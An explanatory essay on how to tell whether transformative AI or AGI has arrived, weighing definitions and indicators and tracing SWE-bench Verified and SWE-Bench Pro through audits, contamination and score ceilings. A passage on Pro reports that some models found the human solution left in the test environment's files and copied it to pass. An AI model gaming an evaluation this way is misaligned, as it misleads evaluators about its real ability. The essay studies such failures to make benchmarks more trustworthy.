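# How to tell whether transformative AI has arrived: coding benchmarks, economic statistics and other indicators

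## What would count as the arrival of transformative AI, and what must an indicator do?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Forecasters, governments and companies plan around both, so they need a way to tell whether either has arrived. They look mostly at benchmarks and economic statistics. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks. The economic statistics include growth, output per hour and the number of people in professional jobs.

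When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society, a learned society for the field, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Someone with a different definition could agree with both men on all the facts about the model and the economy and still reject their statements.

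### Definitions that name different events

The term transformative AI goes back to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (now called Coefficient Giving) that funds work on the risks of AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The short one is the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The longer one is a list, and AI qualifies by fitting any item on it:

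- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages, counting jobs as they stood in 2016.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built on AI that itself drives such a transition.

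Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other. AI could fit the list while lacking many human abilities. For example, a system that only did surveillance might qualify, but it might not show up in a coding test or the growth rate.

How large a change counts is less clear than the comparison with the Industrial Revolution suggests. The world economy grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, far more than in the eighty years usually assigned to that revolution, so one could argue that computers have already brought about a large enough change. Open Philanthropy meant something more extreme, and published a note to distinguish its meaning from ordinary talk of "transformative technologies". *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) reports that some people used "transformative AI" for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and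 others for something much more drastic.

It is also unclear which AI should count as transformative. Suppose this year's models would remake the economy over ten years even if all AI research stopped today, and next year's models would do it in one year. Next year's models would cause the change people experience, but this year's would have been sufficient. Some forecasters think existing AI is "eventually transformative" in this way. If they are right, transformative AI has already arrived on one reading of the definition.

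Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, quantified the change in a 2020 draft forecasting report. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that causes another tenfold acceleration, which would raise world growth from today's 2–3% a year to 20–30%. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra expressed the same threshold in doubling times. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and with transformative AI it would double every two and a half.

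In Cotra's report, the acceleration is the one that would follow *if people used the software everywhere that it was profitable to use it*, a condition that shorter statements of the definition tend to omit. Even Cotra has put it both ways, telling Filan that transformative AI "makes growth go 10x faster" and telling Docker, in *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, that it is "capable of causing" the acceleration. The difference is large, because the first version requires the acceleration to happen and the second requires only that AI could cause it.

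Filan had a different worry, that a definition by effects leaves open what the program is or does. Cotra agreed that this makes the definition less concrete, but had wanted to avoid arguments over whether one program or many would produce the effects, or whether a machine can love. For the forecast itself, Cotra used something more concrete, a single trained model that would produce the transition if it were copied and deployed everywhere. Such a model might be somewhat less capable overall than a person.

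Other definitions are based on the share of human work that AI can do. Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any jobs that do not exist yet. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, uses the threshold of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. Taken literally, Newman's definition includes building, nursing and haulage, which Alexander's excludes, so meeting it would require capable robots.

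The work people do changes over time, so a threshold set as a percentage of that work is less firm than it looks, even if it seems firmer than a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. ParrotRobot, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, raised this problem with OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work", pointing out that more than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, raise it with the investor Vinod Khosla's proposed threshold of AI able to do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Machines have probably taken over more than 80% of what people did for a living in 1800, but nobody counts that as the arrival of AGI.

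Karnofsky dealt with this by freezing the list of jobs at 2016, while Newman let the list grow. This choice can greatly change the result. Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks. Machines learn to do 90 of them, and people turn to 90 new tasks that machines cannot do. Machines can then do 90% of the work on the frozen list, but only 47% (90 of 190 tasks) on the growing one. A frozen list makes arrival easier to declare as the years pass, because the old jobs become less important, whereas a growing list may prevent arrival from being declared for as long as people keep finding new things to do.

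A third group of definitions refers to the human mind rather than the economy. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told Patel that AGI is hard to measure because it is by definition general, and tests are much easier to build for specific abilities. Legg has since described a scale on a Google DeepMind podcast, using "minimal AGI" for an agent whose mental abilities at least match those of a typical person. The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and that Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

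Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, reserves the term AGI for systems near the upper end of that scale. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, described Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test", which checks whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity. Very few people would pass. Hassabis and Legg could therefore disagree for years about whether the same model was AGI.

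*A Definition of AGI* sets the standard at a "well-educated adult" and measures AI against it by adapting the tests psychologists use on people. It divides cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adds the results into one score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. Extensive knowledge cannot mask a missing ability in this score, as it can in a total built from professional exams.

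"Superhuman" AI does better than the best people at a stated range of work. The range must be stated because chess programs have been superhuman at chess for decades. Alexander sets it at 90% of fields and allows different systems to cover different fields, so one could outdo Einstein in physics and another Mozart in music.

### What AI can do and what it has done

Suppose a laboratory builds a system with every ability mentioned so far, but nobody ever uses it. This would satisfy some of the definitions but not others.

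| Definition | Cut-off | Satisfied by the locked-away system? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, short version | A change like the agricultural or industrial revolution | No |
| Karnofsky, item on jobs | Tasks behind most jobs, or over half of wages, in 2016 | Yes |
| Cotra | Tenfold faster world growth if used wherever profitable | Yes |
| Newman, AGI | Over 95% of economic activity, new jobs included | Yes |
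| Alexander, AGI | 90% of knowledge work jobs | Yes |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks that people typically do | Yes |
| Growth threshold listed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Output growth of at least 30% a year | No |

If the answer is yes, the definition is about what AI can do (capability), and if no, about what AI has done (impact). Brynjolfsson and colleagues use "transformative AI" for outcomes and "AGI" for the technology. That usage fits Karnofsky's short definition, but not the item on jobs or Cotra's definition.

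Cotra's definition lies between the two. It is stated in terms of economic growth, which is an impact, but it concerns the growth that *would* happen under a condition, and no statistical office measures that. Judging whether AI has met it means starting from evidence about what the software can do, then using some model of the economy to estimate what full use would lead to. A year of 3% growth therefore rules out arrival by the 30% threshold but not by Cotra's definition, although the two sound alike and people often treat them as one.

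Alexander calls the time between the two kinds of event the "diffusion gap", diffusion being the spread of a technology into ordinary use. The gap runs from the point when AI could do 90% of knowledge work jobs to the point when it actually does half of them. Alexander puts a 25% chance on a gap under three years and a 50% chance on one under ten, reasoning that personal computers took about twenty years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most jobs, and that AI has so far spread faster. These are one writer's judgements, without a formal model behind them. Alexander also gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. Repeating this as a 25% chance that office employment collapses by then would badly misstate the forecast, because it ignores the diffusion gap. If the arrival date and the length of the gap are independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed within three years by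 AI doing half of all knowledge work is 25% of 25%, or about 6%.

Alexander's median estimate of the time from AGI to AI that is superhuman in most fields is four years, which is shorter than the median diffusion gap. By these estimates, the most likely order is AGI, then superhuman AI, then an economy in which AI does half of the knowledge work.

### Early signs, late signs and the weight of evidence

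An indicator is an observable quantity that people use as evidence that a stated kind of AI has arrived. Its threshold is the value at which they take it to signal arrival. A leading indicator moves before the change it is meant to signal, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Economists have long sorted the signs of recession this way. For example, building permits tend to fall before a downturn, and long-term unemployment keeps rising after one ends.

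Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on which event counts as the arrival of transformative AI. Scores on a benchmark of office tasks might rise a decade before AI does half of all knowledge work, but at the same time as minimal AGI arrives. Interest rates and share prices may move before either event, because investors trade on what they expect.

Newman's post, written at the start of 2025, tries to list leading indicators for AGI. Newman reasoned that if AGI was only a few years away, outsiders should soon see AI get better at tasks without clear right answers, agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps) work for hours in open settings such as the internet, adoption spread beyond enthusiasts, spending on data centres grow geometrically, and fundamental breakthroughs arrive about once a year. In that case, many of these indicators should show major progress in 2025 and nearly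 all in 2026. Newman thought the most telling measure was how much AI is speeding up AI research, but it was not on the public list, and perhaps only the leading laboratories can see it.

An indicator can give a false alarm, when its threshold is crossed though transformative AI has not arrived, or it can miss an arrival because the threshold is not crossed. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. If forecasters wait for 6% productivity growth instead of 4%, they will mistake fewer ordinary booms for transformative AI, but they will overlook more real arrivals or notice them later.

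The likelihood ratio brings both errors into one number. It is the probability of an observation if AI of the stated kind has arrived, divided by its probability if it has not. To use it, write the starting belief as odds and multiply:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AGI in Alexander's sense is already here. Suppose also, using figures invented to show the arithmetic, that labour productivity (output per hour worked) grows by more than 4% in only 30% of years after AGI has arrived, because diffusion is slow, and in 3% of years without it. After a year of such growth, the likelihood ratio is 30/3 = 10, so the odds become 10 to 9 and the observer's probability rises to about 53%. After a year with growth of 4% or less, the ratio is 70/97, or about 0.72, and the probability falls from 10% to about 7%.

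A demanding but imperfect coding benchmark, by contrast, is better at ruling out AGI than at confirming it. Suppose the top model has a 99% chance of scoring above 90% if AGI has arrived, and a 60% chance if it has not, since narrower systems can also do well. A score above 90% then has a likelihood ratio of 1.65 and raises the probability that AGI has arrived from 10% to about 15%. A score below 90% has a ratio of 1/40 and lowers that probability from 10% to about 0.3%.

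So the rare boom would be strong evidence for arrival, but an ordinary year would be hardly any evidence against it. The high score would be weak evidence for arrival, and a low one would nearly rule it out. High scores together with ordinary growth would leave this observer close to the starting 10%. The ratios also depend on which event the observer is trying to detect. A year of ordinary productivity growth would be strong evidence against the statement "AI has caused a transition like the Industrial Revolution".

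### Six tests of an indicator

In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so we have to judge an indicator by how people produce it. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong. Does it track what it is meant to measure? How early does it move? How often does it mislead? Can anyone game it? Will it still be published when it is needed? Can people on opposite sides of the debate agree on how to read it?

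Indicators most often fail to track transformative AI because they rely on proxies. The bar exam is a fair way to identify people who can practise law, because almost anyone who passes can also remember last week's work and has some ability to tell real cases from imagined ones. GPT-4 passed after training on an enormous amount of text, but it had no lasting memory and still stated falsehoods as fact. An exam that predicts job performance in people may therefore not predict it in machines. In line with this, people tended to expect AI to pass artificial tests later than it did and to drive cars on real roads sooner than it could. Tasks with real economic stakes are safer indicators, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues think economists still have to investigate how test results relate to economic usefulness.

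Earlier indicators are usually less accurate. Firms replace staff slowly and reluctantly, so employment falls long after AI can do the work. Statistical offices then need months to publish the figure, and they often revise it. Spending on data centres shows up much sooner, but it measures what companies believe about AI, and they may be wrong.

An indicator can mislead because causes other than AI progress can produce the same number. Professional jobs can fall because of a recession, or because an over-excited chief executive dismisses people before the software can do their work. Both would be false alarms. An indicator can also miss real progress. Newman pointed out that regulation and entrenched interests could hold back adoption while AI itself improved quickly, so slow adoption would not be evidence of slow progress. But Newman added that if the obstacle was plain inertia, AI might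 still be too inflexible to fit into a workplace as a new employee does. Interpreting slow adoption therefore requires finding out why firms are holding back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect no sharp boundary for transformative AI in any single series and would watch many, from computing power and wages to interest rates and the share of income that goes to workers.

An indicator can be gamed without fraud. In 1984 a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book by a computer program called Racter. Anyone waiting for the first book by a machine could have counted it, though a human author would hardly have found a publisher for it. Nearly every milestone of the form "the first time an AI does X" can be met in some such easy way, and a developer who wants a high benchmark score can train on tasks that resemble the test. Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI, as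 The Decoder described it, guards against this by giving teams of people full access to a system that has passed a broad suite of typical human tasks and having them spend months looking for a weak point. This test would be hard to game, but it would be slow, and the verdict would depend on who did the searching and how hard they tried.

AI progress can itself spoil a published series. One example is the share of open repair requests in public software projects that an AI can resolve. Once AI can handle a type of request, the people who run the projects will use it to clear the backlog, leaving only the requests AI still cannot resolve. The share could stay flat for years while AI's ability rose sharply. Freezing the list of requests avoids this, but the answers then end up on the internet and in the training data of later models, which is known as contamination. Developers also choose which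 test results to announce and can stop reporting a test whenever they like, whereas governments will almost certainly go on publishing output and employment figures.

The most demanding test of an indicator is whether opponents would agree that it has been met, and a numerical threshold is not enough to ensure that. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. According to the AGI Society's account, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it through the standard software that the organisers use for every model, and 99.9% through an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Both scores are correct, so two people who had bet on a threshold of 90% would each have a case unless they had agreed beforehand which software counts. Forecasters call written rules for settling such questions resolution criteria,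 and "replace", "knowledge work" and "comparable to the industrial revolution" all need them. Karnofsky's longer definition was meant to help people imagine how they might decide, by their own judgement, whether transformative AI had arrived, not to supply such rules.

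## What does SWE-bench Verified measure, and what happened as scores neared the top?

SWE-bench Verified measures how often an AI system can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python programs. From 2024, AI developers routinely quoted scores on it when they released a model, and forecasters used it to judge how close AI was to doing software work unaided. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33% in August 2024, and by June 2026 the best model scored more than 95%. Between those dates, OpenAI, which had published the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

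### One task from start to finish

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, mostly on the website GitHub. Anyone who finds a fault can file a report, called an issue. Someone then writes a change to the code, called a patch, and submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge. A careful contributor also adds tests, short pieces of code that run the program and check the result.

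In 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues turned this record into a benchmark, SWE-bench, by collecting issues that 12 Python projects had already resolved. One task comes from sympy, an algebra library. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), and pasted the lines that caused the crash. The AI system receives the text of this issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It has to search the files, find the cause and edit the code, without access to the human fix or the tests used to grade its work.

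A program then applies the AI's patch and runs two groups of tests. The tests in one group failed on the old code and passed after the human fix. For this task, the new test checks that kernS returns 2\*x/(x-1) for the expression in the report. The tests in the other group passed both before and after the human fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The system passes the task only if every test in both groups passes. Nobody reads the code. The score is the percentage of tasks passed.

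A language model by itself only produces text, so developers put it inside a scaffold, software that lets it open files, run commands and make edits. Changing the scaffold can change the score as much as switching to a new model. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. A version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with different ones. The number of tasks also varies. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results for the 484 of the 500 tasks that Epoch has validated on its own computers.

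### From 1,699 candidates to 500 tasks

The kernS task is fair because the test checks exactly what the issue describes. Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were not fair in this way. In one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user asked why a function ignored its "copy" setting. The test required the code to print a warning that the setting would soon be removed, in the exact words the project's developers chose in a later discussion. A programmer who had only the issue would almost certainly fail.

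To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks chosen at random. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the worst of the three ratings and dropped any task with a 2 or a 3 on either question, along with tasks that had other serious faults. Vague issues affected 38.3% of the tasks and unfair tests 61.1%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. From these it selected the final 500, keeping as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer over an hour and choosing the rest at random.

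GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which accounts for some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

The remaining tasks are mostly small. The reviewers thought an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500, and more than an hour for only 45. These estimates may be low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers complete four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

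Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. About 87% are bug fixes. Brand and Denain concluded that very high scores would be strong evidence that AI can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on its own. That ability is useful, but it leaves out much of what software engineers do, such as designing systems, interpreting vague requests or working in unfamiliar private codebases.

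### A forecast that came true late

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress over the following three years. It forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, up from 72%. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported that the best score had reached only 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Respondents to a separate survey were also too optimistic. They expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%.

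Progress on the scenario's other measures was closer to the forecast, at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. Someone who had tracked only SWE-bench Verified would have thought AI was further behind the scenario than it was.

The size of the miss also depends on how many attempts a model gets, which *AI 2027* did not specify. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 using a method that runs several attempts and picks one to submit. OpenAI's codex-1 produced at least one correct patch in eight tries on 83.9% of tasks. This was within about a point of the forecast, but a user would still have had to find a correct patch among the eight.

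Scores then jumped. Anthropic reported 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Its models passed 85% about nine months later than *AI 2027* had predicted. In June Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5, its counterpart for general release. All four figures are averages over several runs or come from the developer's own tests. By June, the developers no longer agreed that the benchmark was worth running. Anthropic's comparison table has no SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

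### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI had re-examined the benchmark because progress seemed to have stalled, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either the remaining tasks were too hard for the models or the tasks were flawed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked any problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, had serious flaws.

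In about 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the human solution that the issue never mentioned. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors. The task is to make diagrams show the types that programmers have written into their code. The human author wrote a new function named get_annotation, and the tests import it by name. A patch that meets every requirement in the issue but gives the function a different name fails before any test runs.

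In about 26 more tasks, the tests checked for things the task description didn't mention. For example, one sympy pull request fixed three faults in a function, but the task description covered only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven or so tasks had various other flaws.

All of these tasks had passed the 2024 screening, which removed any task that even one of its three reviewers rated as bad. To spot a narrow test, a reviewer has to think of correct solutions that differ from the human one, which is probably much easier after seeing many models fail.

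OpenAI also found that some models were passing tasks that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter named edit_only, but the issue doesn't mention that name. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which the model had evidently learned from public material about Django. A human expert on Django might have known this too, but neither could have relied on such knowledge in an unfamiliar private codebase.

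Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise that had prompted the audit. Recalled details could therefore account for changes of the size that forecasters were trying to interpret. They don't necessarily explain this rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the human patch and the tests, and 15 turns to vary its questions and draw out details that the other model could only have known from training. A separate AI judge rated the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

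All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code of the astronomy library Astropy word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a Django task's ID, produced the content of the issue and the exact fix. The probe shows that leading models had trained on some of the answers, but OpenAI did not publish a count of contaminated tasks, so we can't tell how many points this added.

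OpenAI had a commercial reason to discredit SWE-bench Verified, because models from its competitor Anthropic had held the record for most of the benchmark's history. But the audit also undermined OpenAI's own scores, and anyone can check the reported flaws against the public tests.

### How high could an honest score go?

If 82 of the 500 tasks reject correct solutions, a perfect programmer who had no leaked information and never guessed a hidden detail would pass the other 418, or 83.6%. OpenAI audited only the tasks that o3 did not pass consistently, but flaws in the other 362 hardly affect the calculation, because o3 passed those despite any flaws.

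A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. By this calculation, SWE-bench Verified was nearly saturated at 80.9%, about 97% of the 83.6% maximum. A model could score above 83.6% only by passing flawed tasks, and the table gives the minimum number it would need to have passed.

| Model | Reported | Score | Tasks passed, of 500 | Minimum number of flawed tasks passed, of 82 |
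|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 33.2% | 166 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 74.5% | about 373 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 80.8% | 404 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 93.9% | about 470 | about 52 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 95.5% | about 478 | about 60 |

If OpenAI's reviewers were right, Claude Mythos 5 passed nearly three-quarters of the tasks they had judged extremely difficult or impossible. It may have passed some by remembering the fix and others by skilled guessing. A model that has learned a project's naming conventions might well choose get_annotation without having memorised the patch. The reviewers may also have been too quick to call tasks flawed.

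The forecasts of 85% in *AI 2027* and 88% in the survey were both above the ceiling, so they could come true only if models passed some of the flawed tasks. The ceiling helps explain why progress slowed soon after the summer of 2025, but not why the score was still 74.5% that summer.

Brand and Denain had put the ceiling higher. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard could solve, examined 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark, or 10% if tasks that only one or two systems had solved were included. They settled on 5% to 10%, which puts the ceiling between 90% and 95%. OpenAI's rate of flawed tasks was 59.4%. Applying the 35% rate to OpenAI's 138 difficult tasks would give about 48 flawed tasks and a ceiling of about 90%. The two estimates therefore differ mainly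 because the reviewers judged difficult tasks differently, and Brand and Denain believed they had been strict.

METR's evidence suggests even fewer wrong rejections. It asked project maintainers to review 31 AI patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues, though the sample is small enough that the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR also counted only wrong rejections that had actually happened, and a test that would reject some correct patches may so far have rejected only incorrect ones. As models improve, a larger share of their failures should come from unfair tests, so a flaw that hardly mattered in 2024 could matter a great deal as scores near the top.

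The ceiling therefore lies somewhere between 84% and 95%, and a forecaster's threshold of 90% would fall in the middle of that disputed range. Even people who followed the benchmark closely did not know how high scores could go. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had not been sure that 93.9% was possible. The commenter had been converting scores into the length of task that a model can complete, but had not published the results because, without a known ceiling, they "could really be anything".

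Anthropic examined whether memorisation explained that score. An AI auditor compared each patch with the human-written one and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it, looking for signs such as identical comments, or identical code where other approaches would have worked. Anthropic then scored the models again without the suspicious tasks, which at its reference setting made up 8% to 15% of each of three SWE-bench variants. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so most of its 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified remained. Claude Mythos Preview had also improved on Anthropic's internal coding tests, which were not in any training data.

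This is good evidence that the new model was a better programmer than the old one, but weaker evidence that 93.9% is an accurate score. Anthropic found signs of memorisation, including a patch that reproduced the exact helper functions of the human solution. An auditor that looks for copied code could easily miss a model that writes its own solution but remembers a parameter name that the tests require.

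### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Passing the tests is a lower standard than open-source projects apply, because maintainers also read the code. To measure the difference, METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and decided whether they would merge each one or request changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

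Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by this baseline. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, METR counted that as 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the automated test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR had assumed that maintainers would also reject any patch that failed the tests, and its check on the 27 issues was meant to test this.

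The maintainers rejected some passing patches because they did not really solve the problem and others because they broke other code. They also rejected patches that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Many more of Claude Opus 4's patches passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of them. Most of the gain came from patches that worked but were badly written.

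METR's study gives strong evidence that the gap exists but little evidence about whether it is widening or narrowing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On the scikit-learn tasks alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test scores.

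METR did not claim that the gap showed the models lacked the ability to write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the maintainers comment on it, and better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. Other choices favoured the AI, such as asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. Because the newest model was from 2025, the 24-point gap may not apply to the models that later scored above 90%.

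More recent evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 tasks by the AI company Cognition. Maintainers wrote the tasks, and the grading checks, among other things, whether a patch includes adequate tests and avoids forbidden shortcuts. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5, which scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, scored 46.3% on FrontierCode's main set and 29.3% on its "Diamond" subset. Part of the difference must come from harder tasks, so these figures do not isolate the effect of stricter grading. They do rule out reading the 95% as the share of programming work the model could do.

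### The replacement lasted less than a year

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Pro works the same way but requires larger changes across several files, and it includes private repositories as well as 731 public tasks. At first it seemed to solve the problem. According to Codesota's *SWE-bench* page, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 23% on Pro when it came out, but above 70% on Verified. OpenAI also tested for contamination and found fewer and milder cases on Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete human patch.

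The best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 77.8%. The analysis *How good is Mythos?* put Mythos about three months ahead of the trend on Pro, but noted that memorisation might explain part of the lead.

In May 2026 Datacurve, a startup that was launching a rival benchmark, published an audit of Pro's grading. It picked 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had an AI judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reported that Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. These figures appear to be shares of all the runs, because they add up to the roughly one-third of verdicts that Datacurve considered wrong. If so, the errors on balance lowered the models' scores by about 15 percentage points.

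Datacurve also found that copying had inflated some models' scores. The files of the test environment still contained the human solution, and some models found it and copied it. Copying accounted for about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes in the sample and 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did it. A pass obtained this way is no evidence that the model could have written the patch. The audit covered only about 90 runs per model and relied on an AI judge, and Datacurve stood to gain from the result.

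OpenAI reached a similar verdict in July after a larger review. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them by running tests and inspecting the repositories, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five software engineers reviewed every task. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the first process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of Pro.

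OpenAI also found tests that covered too little. These let incomplete patches pass, so unlike narrow tests and vague or misleading descriptions, they don't lower the ceiling. They were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to the AI-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding those tasks from the flawed ones gives a ceiling of about 77% based on the AI-assisted review, or 75% based on the engineers' findings. The top score of 80.3% was already above both, so Pro had run into the same difficulty as its predecessor in much less time.

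### Choosing a threshold years ahead

Claude Mythos Preview reached 90% on SWE-bench Verified in April 2026. If two people had bet in 2024 on whether AI would do this by the end of 2026, they could still have argued about the result. Anthropic ran the test itself and had made the model available only to selected partners. The score was also above the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit, and Anthropic had found some signs of memorisation. However these disputes were resolved, AI had become much better at programming.

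A ceiling below the threshold can cause two kinds of error. The indicator could miss AGI, because even a brilliant system that had never encountered the projects would score below 90%, or it could give a false alarm, because a weaker system that had trained on the answers could score above 90%. Every leading model trains on public code, so the more likely problem is that they all end up above the threshold whether or not AGI has arrived. The likelihood ratio of a high score is then close to 1, which means the score is almost no evidence either way.

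Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% would not help, because models would have to pass more of the disputed tasks, where memory and lucky guesses matter most. It would be better to estimate the ceiling first, by having several engineers solve a sample of tasks from the descriptions alone and checking whether the tests accept their solutions. If competent engineers pass 85% of the time, a 90% threshold partly measures memory and luck.

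Choosing a harder set of existing tasks helps only for a while, as it did for eight months with Pro. Someone who needs a threshold to last for years would do better to specify how the test is made than to name a particular test. For example, the rules could require maintainers to write 200 new tasks after the model's training has ended, keep them private, and have engineers confirm that each is solvable. The rules would also need to specify the scaffold, the number of attempts, what the model may access while it works, and whether it has to be commercially available. With 200 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 90% would usually score between about 86% and 94%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

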